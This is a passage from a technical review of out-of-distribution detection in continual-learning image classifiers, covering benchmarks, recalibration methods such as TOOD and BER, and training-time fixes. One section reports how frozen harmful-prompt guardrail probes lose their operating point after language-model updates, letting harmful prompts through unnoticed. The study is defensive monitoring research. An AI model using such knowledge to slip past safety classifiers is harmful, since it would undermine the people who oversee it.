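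The timing of the losses also differed. With iCaRL on CIFAR-100, AUROC dropped quickly over the first few stages and then levelled off, while accuracy kept falling. Averaging over tasks partly explains the shape of the AUROC curve. If the newest task always has an AUROC of 90% and every older task 65%, the average is 90% after one task, 77.5% after two, 70% after five and 67.5% after ten. The average levels off even though each task loses the same 25 points as soon as the next one arrives.

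But the same arithmetic applies to average accuracy, which didn't level off. So the model probably kept losing accuracy on old tasks after its AUROC on them had nearly stopped falling. Miao and colleagues say this is because remembering the right label for an old image is harder than telling the image from an unknown one. Another likely reason is that every new class adds another wrong label the model can give an old image, so accuracy can keep falling towards zero, whereas AUROC has little reason to fall far below 50%.

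In a larger comparison, Gupta and colleagues tested more than 450 combinations of 15 continual-learning methods, 14 detectors and several ways of training the network for detection. They conclude that strong continual learning is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for strong detection. Their results clearly support "not sufficient", because LwF detected unknown classes better than DynamicER, which adds new components to the network for each task and was among the most accurate methods.

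Retaining accuracy is "necessary" for detection only in a loose sense. EWC and a similar method, SI, ended with accuracies of about 9% on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, and their AUROC was poor with nearly every detector. So a network that has forgotten almost everything seems to detect badly. Above that level of accuracy, however, the less accurate method sometimes detects better, as LwF did.

#### Changing only the last layer

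Comparisons between whole methods are hard to interpret because the methods differ in many ways. Udayangani and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They kept a pre-trained image network frozen and compared an ordinary last layer with one from a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). Each part of the KAN layer responds only to a limited range of feature values, so learning a new class disturbs fewer of the old responses. The unknown images came from the next task's classes.

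On the bird photos, the KAN layer raised final accuracy from 68.0% to 78.4% but AUROC only from 78.8% to 82.0%, averaged over sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tasks. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the result depended on the number of tasks. With five tasks, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 79.3% while AUROC fell slightly, from 85.4% to 84.8%. With forty tasks, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 74.0% and AUROC from 81.6% to 84.6%.

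Reducing forgetting therefore usually helped detection, but by less than it helped accuracy. A threshold that accepted 95% of images from an older task still let through many more unknown images than one that accepted 95% of images from a recent task. Giving the older tasks narrower response ranges raised AUROC on the birds by another two points, to 83.9%, but accuracy fell slightly, to 78.0%, so reduced forgetting does not explain that gain in detection.

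### How much was missing before the updates

None of these comparisons shows how well the detector would have worked if the network had kept all its data. Gupta and colleagues provide that baseline by continuing to train a network on all current and earlier images at each stage. They report AUROC for networks with extra detection training and the gain over ordinary training, so subtracting the gain gives the AUROC for ordinary training. In the table, accuracy is the average over all stages, forgetting is the average loss on earlier tasks, and AUROC uses confidence as the score. All figures are for CIFAR-100.

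| Method | Accuracy, 20 tasks | Forgetting, 5 tasks | Forgetting, 20 tasks | AUROC, 5 tasks | AUROC, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 77.1% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 74.1% | 74.4% |
| Replay | 53.8% | 35.5 | 37.5 | 67.2% | 63.9% |
| BiC | 59.4% | 17.5 | 16.4 | 68.0% | 62.7% |
| iCaRL | 49.7% | 10.9 | 11.6 | 67.7% | 56.1% |
| LwF | 35.6% | 32.3 | 35.4 | 65.4% | 56.7% |
| DynamicER | 58.1% | 28.1 | 33.9 | 63.9% | 54.0% |

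The baseline network, which kept access to all the data, had an AUROC of about 74%, 26 points short of perfect. Losing access to old data cannot explain that shortfall. Simple replay scored 7 points below the baseline with 5 tasks and more than 10 points below it with 20. About 70% of replay's shortfall from a perfect score with 20 tasks was therefore already present in the baseline.

That way of counting makes the damage look small, because a detector that starts with limited ability can lose most of it without a large drop in AUROC. Random guessing scores 50%, so the baseline is 24 points better than chance. Replay over 20 tasks keeps only 14 of those points, and DynamicER keeps 4.

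The baseline also trains in stages, but the number of tasks hardly affects it. This suggests that repeated training does not in itself harm detection, at least when all the old data remain available. Detection declines steeply when the network learns new classes with few or no images of the old ones.

The forgetting results fit poorly with the view that forgetting drives the loss of detection. iCaRL forgot less than any other method apart from the baseline, and its forgetting barely changed between 5 and 20 tasks, yet its AUROC fell by more than 11 points. Replay forgot about three times as much as iCaRL but ended with an AUROC almost 8 points higher.

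The measures may account for some of this. A method that never learns its tasks very well has less accuracy to lose, and iCaRL's average accuracy dropped from 62.9% with 5 tasks to 49.7% with 20. iCaRL also labels images by class averages, which could hide damage to the last layer here, as it could in the CIFAR-10 experiment. DynamicER's result is harder to explain this way. Its design leaves earlier representations in place, and it was the second most accurate continual-learning method in the table over 20 tasks, but its detector performed close to chance.

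### Why the simplest scores do best

Gupta and colleagues recommend entropy, the energy score and MaxLogit (the largest logit) as the safest default detectors for continual learning. The recommendation is relative to other detectors on the same updated network, where these scores usually separated known from unknown images better. It is compatible with the evidence that updates distort these scores, because they can still perform much worse than they would on a network that kept all its data.

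Stale class statistics also harm some of the alternatives in this benchmark, such as the Mahalanobis detector and OpenMax. Entropy, energy and MaxLogit store no such statistics, but they may still need a new threshold after every update, which a ranking by AUROC does not show.

The ranking of detectors also depends on the continual-learning method. ElAraby and colleagues tested ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with LwF, average AUROC was 72.9% for ViM, 72.2% for the energy score and 66.3% for confidence. With DER, confidence was the best of the three at 69.0%, and ViM had 61.1%. An engineer who changes the continual-learning method may therefore need to change the detector too, and choosing the best of each separately can give a poor combination.

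### What counts as unknown

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from the images they treat as unknown.

| Study | Unknown images | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Six outside image sets | Average over stages |
| ElAraby and colleagues | Outside image sets | Each task over time, and the average |
| Gupta and colleagues | All classes of later tasks | Average over stages |
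| Udayangani and colleagues | Classes of the next task | Last evaluation, and the average |

Future classes come from the same dataset as the known ones, so the photos have a similar style and the detector has to detect that the object is new. A detector can sometimes identify images from outside datasets by differences in style, such as the plain background of a handwritten digit.

However, outside images are not always easier to detect. For iCaRL on CIFAR-100, Miao and colleagues report that the energy score's AUROC was 86.6% for handwritten digits, 73.3% for photos of places and 70.7% for CIFAR-10, but only 62.6% for house numbers and 56.2% for textures. This 30-point spread is far larger than the gap of less than 6 points between the best and worst continual-learning methods in the same benchmark. A different mix of outside images could therefore change the average more than a better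 method would.

The proportion of unknown images also differs. Gupta and colleagues criticise OpenCIL for using equal proportions of known and unknown images, which they consider unrealistic. In their own ten-task protocol, the network has been trained on 10 classes after the first task and 90 are unknown, while after the ninth task it has been trained on 90 and 10 are unknown. But AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on the ratio of known to unknown images, so the criticism matters more for measures such as precision, the share of flagged inputs that are unknown.

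Similar protocols can produce different results. Miao and colleagues and ElAraby and colleagues both tested the energy score with iCaRL on CIFAR-100 in stages of ten classes, using the same type of network and much the same outside images. Their average AUROCs were 70.4% and 58.1%. With WA, the averages were much closer, at 73.0% and 71.9%. The iCaRL networks also differed in average accuracy (60.1% and 53.0%), so training details probably explain some of the AUROC gap. Given this variation, differences of a few points between methods in separate studies mean very little.

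Neither kind of test alone settles the dispute about forgetting. A more direct test would be to track the same known and unknown images through every update and calculate AUROC separately for the old images that the network still labels correctly. If detection fell only for the mislabelled images, forgetting would be enough to explain the loss. Aljundi and colleagues already separate forgotten images from remembered ones, so this comparison is possible.

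### A theorem about known tasks

There is also a mathematical argument that good continual learning and good detection go together. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, start by splitting class-incremental prediction into two parts:

P(class j of task k) = P(task k) × P(class j, given task k)

The network has to identify the task an input belongs to and then the right class within that task. If it gives the correct task a probability of 0.8 and the correct class within that task a probability of 0.9, the probability it gives the correct answer is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Kim and colleagues measure performance by cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability of the correct answer, so the two losses add up to 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33.

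Identifying which task an input belongs to is a form of OOD detection. Each task would have a detector that accepts its inputs and rejects those of all the other tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that if the network's loss on an input is at most η, then there are such detectors with a loss of at most η on that input. This is because a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, for example, must give that class's task at least 0.9 and every other task at most 0.1.

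They also prove the converse, that if every task's detector has a small enough loss and the network classifies well within each task, the network's overall loss must be small. Good detection between tasks and good classification within them are therefore necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning.

The theorem assumes that no input belongs to two classes or two tasks. It applies to a network that has finished training, so it does not describe how updates cause forgetting. It is also about cross-entropy rather than accuracy, and a network that labels inputs correctly can still have a high loss if its probabilities are poorly chosen. Finally, the theorem only shows that suitable detectors exist, not that confidence, entropy or the energy score is one of them.

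The theorem's most important limit is that "OOD" means inputs from other tasks the network has learned. Kim and colleagues call this closed-world detection, and they state that ordinary class-incremental learning does not imply the ability to detect truly unknown inputs. The harsher update in the two-class example shows why. With two old and two new classes, the familiar input had logits (3, 0, 1, 1), so the network gave the correct task a probability of 0.80. The unfamiliar input had logits (1, 0.5, 4, 1), so the network gave the new task a probability of 0.93. The network could separate the known tasks reasonably well and still be badly wrong about an input that belonged to neither. The theorem is therefore compatible with both sides of the dispute about forgetting.

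Kim and colleagues extend the result to unknown inputs by adding one more task, "none of the above". The equivalence still holds, but good performance now includes recognising unknown inputs, so accuracy on known classes is no longer enough to guarantee it. In their construction, the probability of "none of the above" is

Πₖ(1 − dₖ) / (Σₖ dₖ + Πₖ(1 − dₖ))

where dₖ is the probability that task k's detector assigns to the input being its own. Suppose an unknown input arrives and each detector correctly gives it only a 5% chance of belonging to its task. With 10 tasks, the combined probability that the input is unknown is 54%. With 100 tasks it is 0.1%, although no single detector has become any worse.

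## Recalibrating the detector after each update

Engineers can often repair a detector without changing the updated model. If the update raised or lowered all the scores together, a new threshold is enough. If scores fell for some classes and not others, engineers have to correct the scores for each group of classes separately. Neither repair involves retraining, so both take little enough compute to run after every update.

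### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold, engineers run held-out ID inputs through the new version and choose the score at which the detector accepts, for example, 95% of them. One detailed test used detectors of harmful prompts, which are not OOD detectors but also depend on a fixed threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal features of language models and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced each language model with a later public version but kept the classifier and threshold.

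The share of harmless prompts that were flagged doubled or more in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model.

| | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 39.6% |
| After the update, old threshold | 15.1% | 79.1% |
| After the update, new threshold | About 1% | 35.1% |

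AUROC fell only from 91.7% to 91.1%, so checking AUROC alone would have missed the fifteenfold rise in false alarms. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts removed the extra false alarms, but the detector then caught fewer harmful prompts than before the update. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a small drop can hide a larger loss at the strict threshold an operator uses.

An old threshold can also become too lenient. Between two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, the share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell by less than half a point. Users would probably not complain, because false alarms also became rarer.

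The reference inputs need to be familiar ones. Shire and Kim also tried using unlabelled traffic as the reference, keeping the threshold at the same rank among the scores as before the update. This worked when 1% of the prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the detector caught only 21% to 32% of the harmful prompts. An OOD detector that always flags a fixed share of its inputs would have the same weakness, since it would miss more unknown inputs whenever more of them arrived.

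The sample also has to be large enough. With 1,000 ID inputs and a target of 5% false alarms, the true rate typically misses the target by about 0.7 points. With 20 inputs it misses by about 5 points, so a separate threshold for each class would be unreliable if the system stores only 20 images per class.

The detector still needs a new threshold after a correction for feature drift. When Shire and Kim used a linear map to convert the new model's features back to the old feature space, the detector still ranked inputs well. But with the old threshold, the false-alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

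ID data alone can be used to control false alarms, but not the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) controls that share by having people label every flagged input and a small random sample of the accepted ones. The system then picks the lowest threshold that keeps a cautious estimate of the share below a chosen limit. *ASAT* (2025) extends this method to a scoring function that changes over time. The system keeps using the old function and threshold until it finds a valid threshold for the new function. The experiments use a heuristic estimate, but the mathematical guarantee covers a more cautious variant.

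### Why one correction for every input cannot restore the ranking

Applying the same strictly increasing function to every score, such as adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, keeps the scores in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same. FPR@95 doesn't change either, because the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs moves with the scores.

After the harsher update in the four-class example, the familiar input had an energy score of 3.28 and the unfamiliar one 4.12. Adding 5 to the original scores gives 8.28 and 9.12, and halving the original scores gives 1.64 and 2.06, so the unfamiliar input has the higher score either way.

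Temperature scaling is slightly different because it divides the logits, not the finished score, by one number. With more than two classes, this can change the order of the confidence scores. It would not help here because the unfamiliar input has the higher confidence at every temperature. Its largest logit leads the other three by 3, 3 and 3.5, while the familiar input's leads by only 2, 2 and 3.

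### Aligning the energy scores of class groups

TOOD, the method proposed by ElAraby and colleagues, corrects each group of classes by a different amount. A group contains the classes that the model learned together in one task. The first step is to compute a separate energy for each group t, using only the logits of its own classes:

Eₜ(x) = ln Σ exp(zₖ), summed over the classes k in group t

Engineers then run a small calibration set of stored ID images through the model. For each group, they calculate μₜ, the average of Eₜ over the images that belong to that group. The mean-shift version of TOOD moves every group to the level of the newest one:

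Eₜ′(x) = Eₜ(x) + (μ_new − μₜ)

The final score is the largest of the aligned energies. The system therefore does not need to know which task an input belongs to.

In the four-class example, the familiar input has logits (3, 0, 1, 1) and the unfamiliar one has logits (1, 0.5, 4, 1). The first two classes form the old group and the last two form the new group. If the calibration averages are 3 for the old group and 8 for the new one, TOOD raises every old-group energy by 5.

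| Input | Old group | New group | Old group, aligned | New group, aligned | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3.05 | 1.69 | 8.05 | 1.69 | 8.05 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.47 | 4.05 | 6.47 | 4.05 | 6.47 |

The familiar input now scores higher, and any threshold between 6.47 and 8.05 separates the two. The unfamiliar input's new-group energy of 4.05 was higher than any of the familiar input's energies, but it is low for a group whose members average 8.

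TOOD also raises the old-group energies of unknown inputs, so it works only if those energies are clearly below the old group's usual level. If the unfamiliar input had an old-group energy of 3.20, its final score would be 8.20 and the order would still be wrong.

The second version of TOOD uses medians, which a few extreme images affect less than they affect averages. It also corrects for differences in spread:

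Eₜ′(x) = m_new + (Eₜ(x) − mₜ) · d_new / dₜ

mₜ is the group's median energy on the calibration images, and dₜ is the median distance of those energies from mₜ. Suppose the medians are again 3 and 8, and dₜ is 0.5 for the old group and 1 for the new one. The familiar input scores about 8.1 and the unfamiliar one about 4.9. The gap is wider than with the mean shift because an energy of 1.47 is unusually low for a group whose energies stay close to 3.

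Aligning the levels is essential. When ElAraby and colleagues divided each group's energy by its spread without aligning the levels, the average AUROC over five continual-learning methods and two datasets fell by 3.6 points. TOOD, which aligns them, raised it by 3.1 points.

#### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows average AUROC over all stages for the five CIFAR-10 tasks, based on three training runs per method.

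| Continual-learning method | Confidence | Energy score | TOOD, mean shift | TOOD, medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 69.0% | 61.2% | 69.3% | 68.6% |
| BiC | 68.3% | 67.2% | 71.6% | 70.6% |
| LwF | 66.3% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| iCaRL | 63.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| WA | 74.2% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 78.2% |

TOOD helped most with DER, which does not control the level of the logits. It made little difference with WA, which already rescales them. On CIFAR-100, WA's AUROC went from 71.9% to 71.7%, while the mean shift raised BiC's from 65.6% to 68.4%.

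DER's gain is less impressive compared with plain confidence, which reached 69.0% without any calibration images. The mean shift lowered DER's FPR@95 from 74.1% to 68.3%, but the system would still accept about two-thirds of unknown images.

Part of the gain comes from an extra term that ElAraby and colleagues used in all their main experiments. It adds half the difference between the two largest aligned energies to the final score, which raises the score most for inputs that clearly match one group. In the four-class example with the mean shift, it would raise the scores from 8.05 and 6.47 to 11.23 and 7.68. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the term added 2.4 points for DER and 0.9 for iCaRL but lowered BiC's result by 1.1. iCaRL's total gain in the table is at most 0.6 points, so aligning the levels may not have helped it on average.

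#### Why the average for iCaRL barely moves

This small average gain seems to conflict with another result from the same study, in which TOOD recovered most of the 35 points of AUROC that iCaRL had lost on the first task.

Much of the difference comes from the averaging, which is done first over the tasks learned so far at each stage and then over the five stages. The last stage has five tasks, so the first task's score there counts for 1/25 of the average. If TOOD recovers 30 points on that score, the average rises by only 1.2 points. The first stage makes up a fifth of the average, but it has only one group, so there is nothing to align.

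Even 1.2 points is twice the reported gain, and TOOD presumably helped the first task at some earlier stages too. Unless the plotted run was unusual, TOOD must have caused losses elsewhere, and newer classes are a likely place. In the four-class example, TOOD raises the unfamiliar input's score from 4.12 to 6.47. A new-class image with an energy of 6 and little response from the old group would rank above the unfamiliar input before the correction and below it afterwards.

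#### Calibration data and limits

TOOD needs a record of which classes the model learned together, and class-incremental systems normally keep one. The exact grouping matters little, since splitting each group into smaller ones lowered the average AUROC by only 0.5 points.

TOOD also needs stored ID images from every group. ElAraby and colleagues used 200 for CIFAR-10 and 700 for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, results were unstable with fewer than 20 images in total and changed little beyond 50 to 100. Methods such as LwF, which otherwise store no images, have to set some aside for TOOD.

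A replay buffer is a convenient source of calibration images, but the model has already trained on them. Hwang, Kim and Whang (2025), in *T-CIL*, found that networks correctly labelled almost 100% of their stored images, a far higher share than for new images of the same old classes. Stored images may therefore have unusually high energies. In the four-class example, if they gave an old-group average of 7 instead of 3, TOOD would raise the old group by only 1, and both inputs would score 4.05.

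TOOD's mean shift can also make detection worse. In a single run on ImageNet with 100 tasks, it raised AUROC from 59.2% to 65.2% for BiC but lowered it from 70.1% to 65.7% for WA. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, however, TOOD improved WA by 7.4 points. Engineers therefore can't decide whether to use TOOD from the continual-learning method alone, and need to compare AUROC with and without it on their own model.

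TOOD cannot undo manifold crowding, because it uses only the logits. In the artificial problem with sixteen clusters, it improved the average AUROC by up to 5.1 points, but only while the clusters stayed separate.

### Correcting the logits without stored images

An earlier method by He and Zhu also uses the groups in which a model learned its classes, but it needs no calibration images. Its first step, bias correction, divides each logit by the size of its class's weights. The second step, confidence enhancement, checks whether the model clearly prefers one class within the group it has chosen. It takes the largest probability p_max and divides it by the entropy of the probabilities in that class's group:

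score = p_max / (H + 0.00001), where H = −Σ pₖ log_M pₖ over the M classes in the group

The small constant prevents division by zero. Suppose the new classes in the four-class example have weights of size 2 and the old ones have weights of size 1. Bias correction changes the familiar input's logits to (3, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and the unfamiliar input's to (1, 0.5, 2, 0.5). Their confidence scores become 0.82 and 0.55, so the familiar input already scores higher. The entropies are 0.42 and 0.85, which makes the final scores about 1.96 and 0.65. The familiar input's score is now about three times the unfamiliar input's.

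He and Zhu tested the method on CIFAR-100, treating the next task's classes as OOD. The networks learned new classes from labels produced by a clustering algorithm, not by people. The table includes ODIN, an older detector that divides the logits by a large temperature and slightly alters the image before scoring it.

| Score | AUROC, 20 tasks | AUROC, 10 tasks | AUROC, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
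| Confidence | 67.9% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Energy score | 70.7% | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| ODIN | 72.3% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Bias correction only | 70.8% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Confidence enhancement only | 71.2% | 71.9% | 70.6% |
| Both steps | 75.4% | 73.6% | 72.9% |

Either step alone did about as well as the energy score. Together they beat every alternative, and the gain was largest over 20 tasks, though the FPR@95 was still 79.3%, compared with 85.5% when confidence was used as the score. When He and Zhu combined both steps with another continual-learning method, the AUROC over 20 tasks was slightly higher, at 76.2%. All their tests used CIFAR-100.

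### Calibrated probabilities and OOD detection

Calibration research instead aims to make confidence match accuracy on known classes. A perfectly calibrated model can be useless for OOD detection. Suppose a classifier gives every input, known or unknown, a confidence of 70% and labels 70% of the known inputs correctly. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 50%. Now suppose another classifier gives all known inputs a confidence of 50% and all unknown inputs 30%, and labels 95% of the known inputs correctly. It is badly calibrated, but its AUROC is 100%.

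*Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024) tested whether standard calibration methods still work when a model learns in stages. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, a network trained with replay had a calibration error of 38.4%, compared with 14.6% for one trained on all the data at once. Temperature scaling with held-out images of the newest task reduced the replay network's error to 23.7%. Adding held-out images from earlier tasks, a method the researchers call Replayed Calibration, reduced it to 14.6%.

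However, the network's accuracy fell from 40.4% to 15.3%. Temperature scaling alone cannot change a predicted label, but the researchers kept each temperature in place while training on the next task, which probably changed what the network learned. Results differed on satellite images, where Replayed Calibration with a separate multiplier and offset for each class cut the error from 11.1% to 4.7% and raised accuracy from 80.6% to 85.0%.

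Replayed Calibration needs old images that the model has not trained on, and reserving them leaves fewer for replay. When Hwang and colleagues reserved a quarter of the memory, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 56.3% to 53.6%. Their alternative trains on all the stored images, then alters them slightly so that the network misclassifies some of them, making larger changes to images from old classes. Engineers then use the altered images in place of unseen ones to choose the temperature. This reduced average calibration error from 27.7% to 5.7%, compared with 16.3% for temperature scaling on new-task images alone. With WA on Tiny-ImageNet, the method increased the error from 11.0% to 11.4%, probably because WA had already rescaled the logits.

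One temperature cannot suit all classes if the network is much more overconfident on some than on others. Yun and colleagues therefore use two temperatures, and a small extra network chooses between them for each input. Its choice depends on the class probabilities, how far the largest logit exceeds the others, and how much probability goes to old and new classes. Their method had an average calibration error of 4.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.0% for the method of Hwang and colleagues in the same tests. A version that was given the task each image came from, and used a separate temperature for each task, had an error of 5.9%. Grouping inputs by the task in which the model learned their class is therefore not necessarily best for calibration.

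Using two temperatures can also change the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the four-class example, a temperature of 1 for the familiar input and 2 for the unfamiliar one would give confidence scores of 0.76 and 0.62, which is the right order. With the temperatures swapped, the familiar input would score even further below the unfamiliar one. Yun and colleagues measured only calibration, so their results do not show which effect is more common.

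Comparing continual-learning methods also suggests that a better-calibrated method is not always better at detection. Even with two temperatures, BiC had a calibration error of 26.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.0% for iCaRL. But in separate experiments by ElAraby and colleagues on the same dataset, the energy score detected unknown images better with BiC (65.6% AUROC) than with iCaRL (58.1%).

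## Training the model so that detection survives updates

Recalibration adjusts the scores after training. Engineers can also prepare the model for detection while updating it, by training on examples of unfamiliar inputs or by stopping later tasks from changing the weights that earlier ones depend on. This can fix problems that recalibration cannot, but it takes more computation, and some methods greatly reduce accuracy.

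### A separate classifier for detection

Miao and colleagues designed Bi-directional Energy Regularization (BER) to correct the two biases they had found in OpenCIL: images of old classes score too low, and OOD images score too high when the network assigns them to new classes. After each update, BER freezes the network and trains an extra output layer on its features. The system labels images with the original output layer and takes the energy score from the extra one, so the detection training cannot reduce classification accuracy. The next update also starts from the original output layer.

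BER makes its own OOD examples by blending two images from different new classes:

x̄ = β · xᵢ + (1 − β) · xⱼ

where β is a random number between 0 and 1. An even blend of a cat and a truck, for example, is neither. Training lowers the energy score of a blend if it is above one limit, and raises the score of a real new-class image if it is below another. The penalty is the square of the distance to the limit, so images already on the right side have no effect.

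For the old classes, BER blends a stored image m with a new-class image x and raises the energy score of the result:

m̄ = λ · x + (1 − λ) · m

Miao and colleagues blend new images into the few stored ones to add variety. They set λ to 0.002, so the new image contributes only 0.2% of the blend and changes a pixel's brightness by at most about 0.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. So the benefit probably comes from raising the scores of the stored images themselves.

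BER never uses blends of old images as OOD examples. Stored images tend to be typical of their class, so their features lie near its centre. Training the detector to reject blends of them would shrink the region it accepts as the old class.

The table compares BER's AUROC with that of the plain energy score and of the best of nine detectors that need no extra training.

| Method | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100, best without training | CIFAR-100, BER | ImageNet, energy | ImageNet, best without training | ImageNet, BER |
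|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70.4% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 65.6% | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| BiC | 69.8% | 70.6% | 71.8% | 70.2% | 71.1% | 71.9% |
| WA | 73.0% | 76.1% | 76.8% | 66.6% | 68.7% | 69.1% |
| FOSTER | 75.8% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 69.4% | 70.2% | 70.5% |

BER came first in every case, beating the energy score by 0.6 to 3.8 points but the best untrained detector by only 0.3 to 2.0. The second margin understates BER's practical advantage, because the best untrained detector varied from case to case and an engineer would not know in advance which one to pick. However, BER's FPR@95 was still between 75% and 88%, so the system would accept most unknown images.

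Miao and colleagues also tested the two halves of BER separately with iCaRL on CIFAR-100. The new-class half raised average AUROC over the six sets of unknown images by 2.2 points, the old-class half raised it by 1.6, and both together raised it by 3.8. The combined gain is almost exactly the sum of the separate gains, which fits the idea that the two halves correct different problems.

#### BER compared with TOOD

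ElAraby and colleagues ran BER on their own networks and compared it with TOOD, which realigns the energy scores of class groups without training. The table shows average AUROC, and the TOOD results are for its mean-shift version.

| Score | iCaRL, CIFAR-10 | BiC, CIFAR-10 | iCaRL, CIFAR-100 | BiC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 65.9% | 67.2% | 58.1% | 65.6% |
| TOOD | 66.5% | 71.6% | 58.4% | 68.4% |
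| BER | 73.5% | 69.5% | 57.7% | 68.5% |
| BER and TOOD | 74.3% | 68.0% | 58.4% | 66.9% |

The two BER rows each come from a single training run, while the others are averages over three. BER's 7-point lead over TOOD for iCaRL on CIFAR-10 is large compared with the variation between runs, since the energy score there had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For iCaRL on CIFAR-100, BER scored 0.4 points below the untreated energy score, but this is well within the variation between runs and is better read as no gain than as harm.

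This result is still far below the 3.8 points that Miao and colleagues gained with the same continual-learning method and dataset. Their network started from an AUROC about 12 points higher. A new last layer cannot recover distinctions that the frozen features have lost. Worse features may therefore explain why BER did not help, but neither study tested this.

Combining BER with TOOD lowered BiC's AUROC on both datasets, possibly because TOOD estimates each group's usual score from stored images, which BER has just trained the detection layer to score highly. Fresh images of the same classes would then score below that estimate.

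### Changing how the whole network learns

In their benchmark, Gupta and colleagues tested three methods that change the training of the entire network, including its features.

LogitNorm divides the logit vector by its length before computing the loss. Logits of (8, 0) and (16, 0) both become (1, 0), so the network can't reduce its loss just by scaling up the logits. Such scaling tends to produce high confidence on unfamiliar inputs too.

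Outlier Exposure adds outside images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes on these images. The benchmark used 300,000 outside images. PixMix mixes training images with pictures of fractals and keeps the original labels, which makes the network less sensitive to odd textures and patterns. It doesn't require examples of unknown objects.

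Gupta and colleagues combined each method with six continual-learning methods, using confidence as the score. The table shows the changes in average accuracy and AUROC, in percentage points, for CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. ER-ACE is a variant of replay.

| Method | LogitNorm, accuracy | LogitNorm, AUROC | Outlier Exposure, accuracy | Outlier Exposure, AUROC | PixMix, accuracy | PixMix, AUROC |
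|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | +2.4 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +6.9 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| ER-ACE | 0.0 | +0.6 | −6.5 | +0.6 | −2.1 | +0.3 |
| BiC | −24.3 | +2.2 | −6.2 | +7.4 | +1.2 | +3.3 |
| iCaRL | −16.5 | −0.4 | −32.8 | −7.6 | +4.3 | +3.0 |
| LwF | −3.1 | −0.8 | −19.3 | −2.0 | +1.7 | +3.0 |
| DynamicER | +0.1 | +0.6 | +6.9 | +2.5 | +4.4 | +1.6 |

PixMix was the safest choice. It improved accuracy and detection for every method except ER-ACE, and with 20 tasks it raised iCaRL's accuracy by 7.6 points and its AUROC by 5.1. Outlier Exposure improved detection the most, but with iCaRL it cut accuracy from 57.7% to 24.9% and worsened detection. Simple replay worked reasonably well with all three.

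The worst losses in accuracy occurred with methods that restrict how far the new version can depart from the old one. BiC, iCaRL and LwF all do this, and they were the three that lost accuracy with LogitNorm. LogitNorm and Outlier Exposure also constrain the network's outputs, which may conflict with that restriction, whereas PixMix changes only the images. The benchmark did not test this explanation, and some of the losses may have other causes. For example, LwF had to be trained with a lower learning rate when combined with Outlier Exposure.

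In OpenCIL, Miao and colleagues used LogitNorm to train only a separate detection layer. This left accuracy unchanged but did little to improve detection. Compared with the energy score of the original network, AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose by 0.1 points for iCaRL and 0.9 for BiC, and fell by 1.0 for WA and FOSTER.

#### Better detection or less damage from updates

A method can improve detection without making it more resistant to updates. In Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, the network that kept all its data also improved, by 1.4 points with LogitNorm, 2.4 with Outlier Exposure and 2.0 with PixMix. The gap between that network and one trained with replay is a better measure of how much updates harm detection.

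The gap was 9.7 points without any of these methods, 8.5 with PixMix, 7.3 with LogitNorm and 5.2 with Outlier Exposure. BiC's gap also shrank by about half with Outlier Exposure, from 9.8 points to 4.8. DynamicER's gap hardly changed. It was 16.2 points without any of the methods and between 16.1 and 16.9 with them, so they improved its detection without noticeably reducing the damage from updates.

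Outlier Exposure carries a further risk in a system that keeps adding classes, because an object used as an outlier in training may belong to a known class after a later release. If the outliers for iNaturalist's classifier included a rare worm and a later release added that worm, the network would have to learn to recognize something it had been trained not to assign to any class. Engineers would need to check the outlier set against the class list at every update.

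### Narrower responses for older tasks

Udayangani and colleagues' method, TA-KAN, keeps a pre-trained image network frozen. For each task, it trains a few prompts, which are short lists of numbers that the network processes along with the image. It also trains keys that represent the task's typical features, and a final Kolmogorov–Arnold layer.

An ordinary last layer multiplies each feature by a weight. The KAN layer instead compares each feature z with a row of evenly spaced centres and computes a response for every centre c:

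φ = exp(−(z − c)² / (2(αs)²))

where s is the spacing between centres and α sets the width of the response. Each class then has its own weight for each response. A feature exactly on a centre gives a response of 1. A feature one spacing away gives 0.61 if α is 1, but only 0.14 if α is 0.5. With narrow responses, an unknown input therefore has to match a known class more closely to produce the same logit.

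Udayangani and colleagues introduced different widths because, with a uniform KAN layer, false positive rates were highest for the oldest tasks. In TA-KAN the width for task t of N is

αₜ = α_min + (1 − α_min)(t − 1)/(N − 1)

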